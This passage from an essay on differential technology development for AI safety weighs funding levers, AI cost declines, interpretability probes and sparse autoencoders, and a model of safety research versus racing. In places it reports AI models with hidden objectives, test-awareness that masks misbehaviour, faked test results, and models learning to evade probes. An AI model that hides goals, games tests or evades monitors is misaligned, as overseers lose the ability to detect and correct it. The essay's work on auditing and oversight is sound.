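The seven cases can help a funder choose which AI tools to support only if that choice affects what gets built, and some people doubt that it does. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives determine which technologies people build, and roughly in what order, so funding a favoured technology mostly wastes money.

### Can anyone steer technology?

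Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" supports part of this view. It holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg illustrates it with the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage imagined in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991.

The example also shows that the conjecture is little help in predicting when a technology will arrive. Sandberg notes that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts accurately enough, so the delay of more than 160 years was not physically necessary. The conjecture covers the whole future of civilisation, whereas a funder who wants a safety method to arrive before a dangerous model cares about the next few years.

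Clancy gives reasons to expect policy to affect when technologies arrive more than whether they do. Only a few of the possible inventions may be useful, and people, unlike evolution, can look ahead, so different routes may lead to the same major technologies. On the other hand, new technologies combine older ones, so the number of possible inventions is enormous, and inventors have explored them haphazardly. Those that get an early lead, often by accident, attract more research and pull further ahead.

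The mathematician John von Neumann was more pessimistic, writing in 1955 that any separation of useful from harmful technology "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". Clancy (2024) replies in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that even several years of separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

In AI the head start may be shorter still. Anthropic expected rivals to match its restricted hacking model within six to twelve months. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. A safeguard that arrives a year early could cover most of the period when only a few companies have a dangerous ability.

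The historical evidence for steering technology depends on which cases count. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argues in *No True Scotland* against dismissing premodern societies as not properly technological. He considers several criteria, such as building great monuments or contributing to the industrial revolution, and finds none defensible. The surviving record is also skewed. For example, in the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers taller than almost anything in Rome, but they burned down completely. Maas would admit a wide range of cases and then weigh each one.

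This is a good rule for a report on pumps and stoves, which are much more recent than the Kushan towers. But Maas's examples, such as a large hierarchical society without writing, show that technology can take different paths, not that anyone chose the path deliberately. The Danish wind industry is better evidence of steering, because the government set out to give turbine makers enough orders and succeeded.

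### When speeding up a technology works

Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to relying on bans alone. Bans have worked when few people wanted the technology, as with human cloning, or when it needed large, visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do. They have mostly failed against things that are cheap, easy to hide and in demand, such as encryption software in the 1990s. AI is somewhere in between, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre, but anyone can copy a finished model that its developer has published.

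A ban also has to hold everywhere. Suppose twenty laboratories could release a harmful tool, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 64 per cent. The same arithmetic favours a protective project, because only one funder needs to see its value.

The Manhattan and Apollo projects, the famous examples of acceleration, probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. They are poor guides for safety funders, who need technologies they can speed up with much less money.

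Sandberg suggests favouring technology that acts directly on the cause of the danger, and for which people can agree on whether it works. He wants researchers to already have a working core to improve, since entirely new tools may take too long. He also favours neglected and unglamorous subjects, because researchers tend to learn the most from the first investigations of a new area.

Quantum-resistant encryption meets these conditions well. It blocks a foreseeable attack, specialists can try to break it, and it replaces encryption that every computer already uses. Proof checkers and software repair also meet them fairly well. A method for making chatbots wiser would meet them poorly, because people disagree about what wisdom is.

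Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable". That seems about right, so a funder has to examine each proposal.

### How AI differs from pumps and stoves

A few companies train the leading AI models. If one of them adopts a safety method, millions of people get it at once, whereas IDE had to train thousands of well-drillers. But the company can drop the method just as quickly. And as open models catch up, more people can run a capable model without its developer's safeguards.

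The models are also general. A treadle pump can only lift water, but a model trained to repair software can also attack it, which makes it hard to favour a single capability. But a model trained to be honest about its work may also be honest in law, medicine and accounting, without a separate programme for each.

Much of the harm from AI would fall on people other than the customer, as stove smoke falls on neighbours, so customers will demand too little protection against it. Once buyers can see which models fake test results, funders can leave that problem largely to the market and spend their money on dangers to outsiders.

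The most striking difference is how fast the incumbent technology gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. In Bangladesh, the price of the cheapest diesel pump fell from about $500 to under $200 between the early 1980s and 2000. At the estimated rate, AI goes through the same proportional fall in about four and a half months.

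The estimate is rough. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. The price of reaching any given score also falls more slowly over time, by about 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent after two years. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which may explain some of the fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, though still 5 to 10-fold a year.

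This makes it hard for a safer kind of AI to compete with ordinary models. If it starts at the same price and becomes five times cheaper every year, it will still cost nearly seven times as much as an ordinary model after two years. If the gap keeps widening, the subsidy needed to close it grows without limit, as the learning curves for wind turbines showed.

A safeguard added to ordinary models is in a much better position. Suppose it doubles the cost of running a model. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they halve in a little over three months, so customers who accept the safeguard pay what they would have paid without it about three months earlier. If prices fall only 5-fold a year, the delay is about five months. A company in a close race may still refuse the safeguard, but it can't claim that adding it would make the product unaffordable.

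Cheaper AI also gives customers a strong reason to pay for tools that check its work cheaply. If a task needs $1 of AI work and $1 of human checking, checking is half the cost. If the AI work costs only 8 cents a year later and the checking still costs $1, checking is 93 per cent of the total.

### Five questions for a proposed capability

The earlier cases suggest five questions that a funder or laboratory can ask before it supports a tool.

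| Question | The experience behind it |
|---|---|
| Who will pay for it or use it once support ends? | Most American grantees had no customers, but Bangladeshi workshops did |
| Who does the last step? | Volunteers have patched about one in eight of the software flaws that Anthropic reported |
| Will the next general model make it obsolete? | ARIA cancelled an £18 million award because ordinary models were about to supply the same abilities |
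| Does it raise general capability more than safety? | Some popular "safety" scores rise whenever a model gets bigger |
| Does anyone measure the reduction in risk directly? | India counted stoves while kitchens stayed smoky |

A lack of customers need not rule a project out. Basic research often has none, and a funder may reasonably pay for it indefinitely. But the funder should know at the start that the project may need indefinite funding, and budget for it.

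### Interpretability tools

Interpretability tools read what goes on inside a model, and they might show that it is hiding something even when its answers look fine.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers run the model on examples labelled, say, harmful or harmless, and find a weight for each number so that the weighted total is high for the harmful ones. They then use that total to flag new text. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

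A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from many thousands. Researchers look at the text that triggers each feature and try to name it. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

Companies have begun to pay for interpretability research. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times in 2026 with Goodfire, an interpretability company backed by Anthropic, as OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion that February. *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd* (Seyfferth, 2026) repeats the $5 billion figure but takes it from The Information, so the figure rests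 on one outlet's reporting.

The price that a company considers paying after an embarrassing failure is weak evidence of sustained use. OpenAI may have wanted Goodfire's researchers more than its tools. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A sale could also have made things worse for everyone else, since an independent company can serve several developers.

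Probes provide better evidence. In January 2026 Google DeepMind's researchers reported that probes were already helping to catch misuse in Gemini, its public model. Gemini's revenue can support cheap monitoring of this kind after the grants end. Sparse autoencoders have no such routine use, and would probably lose most of their support if a few laboratories lost interest.

In the last step, somebody has to act on what the tool finds. A probe can block a request automatically, but a suspicious feature needs a researcher to interpret it and a manager willing to delay a release. In September 2025, Anthropic's staff found activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicating that the model was probably being tested. When they suppressed it, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This was useful to know, and Anthropic released the model. The decision may well have been right, but Anthropic also stood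 to earn money from it. An outside auditor with access to the same tools would be a helpful check.

A new model has new activations, so researchers have to rebuild their tools for it. This is quick for a probe but expensive for a sparse autoencoder. General progress may also help, because AI agents can do more and more of the feature labelling. Funders should therefore be wary of paying people to do by hand what a model will do cheaply in a year. They have more reason to pay for things that stay useful when the model changes, such as test cases with known answers. Researchers should still need the tools, because making a model stronger does not make its inner workings easy to read.

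So far these tools seem to have done little to make models more capable, but this could change. Goodfire has used interpretability during training to reduce made-up answers, which would make a product more reliable and easier to sell. Training this way also carries a particular risk. If a developer rewards a model for not triggering a probe, the model may learn to do the same bad things with different activations that the probe can't detect. A funder could support probes as monitors and require grantees to keep them out of training.

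Researchers have measured their ability to detect problems in AI models more convincingly than the harm those models cause. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the training data may have helped the successful teams more than the interpretability tools did.

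In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders could spot harmful requests better than simple probes. The probes did better, and the team moved much of its effort elsewhere. Funders should want laboratories to respond to evidence this way. Autoencoders may still help find unknown problems, where nobody has the labelled examples that a probe needs.

If these answers are right, probes no longer need much charitable money. Donors would do more good by paying for independent auditors and a collection of models with planted flaws, because companies have less reason to provide either.

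### Grants, purchases, standards and liability

| Lever | What it rewards or punishes | Earlier example | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Promising proposals | American small grants | Support may end before anyone uses the result |
| Purchase commitments | Finished products that pass a test | The Danish utilities' agreement to install 100 megawatts | Someone has to write the test |
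| Standards | Products that fall short | Chinese stove inspections | Companies may neglect whatever the standard omits |
| Liability | Harm that has already happened | Lawsuits against American turbine makers | No company could pay for the worst harms |
| Developers' own choices | Whatever the company values | OpenAI's work on human feedback | Competition can change them |

Grants suit early research, when nobody can describe the finished product. In early 2025 the American foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, and that summer Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund with several partners. Both sums are small compared with a $5 billion takeover. Clancy's 2024 report left AI out of its estimates partly because companies, rather than universities, drive its progress. Grants to universities may therefore affect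 AI less than they would affect biology.

A purchase commitment suits a tool when the buyer can specify in advance what it must do. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that supplied poor countries with a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. A buyer of interpretability tools could promise to pay for any tool that finds at least eight out of ten flaws planted in models the tool's makers haven't seen, and would owe nothing if every tool failed.

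Liability is a natural response to harm that falls on outsiders, but it weakens as the harm grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help a little, though no insurer could cover the full amount either.

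The companies' own choices can take effect fastest, since managers can move computing power to safety research in a day. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that regulators should require leading companies to use at least 25 per cent of their computing power for published safety research. Its proposal also included the option of limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1 per cent a month. The computing rule is easier to enforce, but a company could relabel ordinary research as safety work.

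### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to turn differential technology development into a movement. He introduced "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay. The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" can mean defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. Examples include secure software, better ways of checking claims online and systems that clean indoor air.

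In January 2025 Buterin argued for liability rules on AI and, if those proved too weak, for the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, mostly for open and verifiable software and hardware.

The d/acc programme combines Bostrom's aim of reducing risk with Schumacher's preference for small technologies that people can control themselves. The two aims often fit together. For example, an air filter protects a classroom without a central authority. But Anthropic's restricted hacking model, if it lowers risk, does so by keeping control in one company's hands. Supporters of d/acc have to decide which aim matters more when the two conflict.

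Buterin also wants many people to decide which public projects get funded, through voting schemes that give weight to the number of supporters. This could keep a single panel's tastes from determining the choice. But he accepts that such schemes can become popularity contests, and tools that protect strangers from rare disasters are seldom popular.

### Can anyone foresee the benefits?

Inventors and officials have a poor record of predicting what a technology will do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, so he published it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

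Sandberg replies that some effects are much easier to foresee than others. Physicists knew that an atomic bomb would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release more energy. Gradual improvement also helps, since people can see what the present version does and ask what a better one would do. For example, people who had used earlier language software could predict that better models would write more convincing scams.

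Most of these examples involve foreseeing a danger, which is easier than foreseeing that a defence will work. The stove designers knew which danger they were fighting and still failed to reduce it. A sensible funder would therefore pay in stages and measure the result before each new payment. This works for defences that detect planted flaws, but much less well for those meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

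### Can safety work excuse racing?

Critics' more serious worry about AI is that a company can use its safety spending to reassure regulators, recruits and its own staff while it builds more dangerous models faster. Safety researchers may then do harm by making the AI race look responsible.

Nobody knows how much risk safety work removes, so it is unclear whether that work justifies any given speed of AI development. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that the first superintelligent AI would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrived immediately, and that each year of safety research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point.

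Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around this unknown. A laboratory divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the danger of every later model by e^(−*S*). A regulator wants to promise both a monthly limit on risk and, to stop a foreign rival from taking the lead, a maximum delay of a year.

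Gan takes his starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development runs at full speed for 18 months. He then works out how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises:

- Without safety research, the final model is about 57 times too dangerous. Dividing the danger by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
- If all computing goes to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months.
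- Development can last 30 months at most, which is the original 18 plus the year of delay.
- If safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2 divided by 30) as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

Gan also finds a plan that works when productivity is at least 69 per cent of his assumed value. The laboratory stops capability research for a year and puts all its computing into safety. It then follows the original development path a year late. By then its computing has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 per cent productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, but customers get no service for 30 months.

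If safety research achieves nothing, however, slowing development by fixing minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. This is because the laboratory would spend longer with each dangerous model. The result assumes that the danger ends when the most capable model arrives. Taking computing only from customers, without slowing capability research, would leave the risk unchanged.

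The uncertainty is wide. McAleese's guess of one point off a 50 per cent risk amounts, in Gan's terms, to reducing the danger by about 3 per cent a year, while Gan starts by assuming 64 per cent. The two estimates describe different situations, since Gan's laboratory has far more computing power and much better models to help it. But if the true figure were near McAleese's, no plan would come close to keeping both promises.

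Gan says his numbers are judgments, and other forecasters give much lower risks, but the basic argument doesn't depend on them. A company that says its safety work allows it to move fast is making a claim about how much danger that work removes, and it should have to show evidence. Neither spending on safety nor a high score on a test that every larger model passes is evidence for that claim.

Planted-flaw trials could help show whether safety research is keeping up with AI capabilities. Before each release, outside auditors could search for faults deliberately hidden in copies of the new model and publish how many they missed. If they missed fewer each year even as models grew stronger, safety research would be gaining. If they missed more, a regulator would have a reason to slow the company down, however much it was spending on safety.
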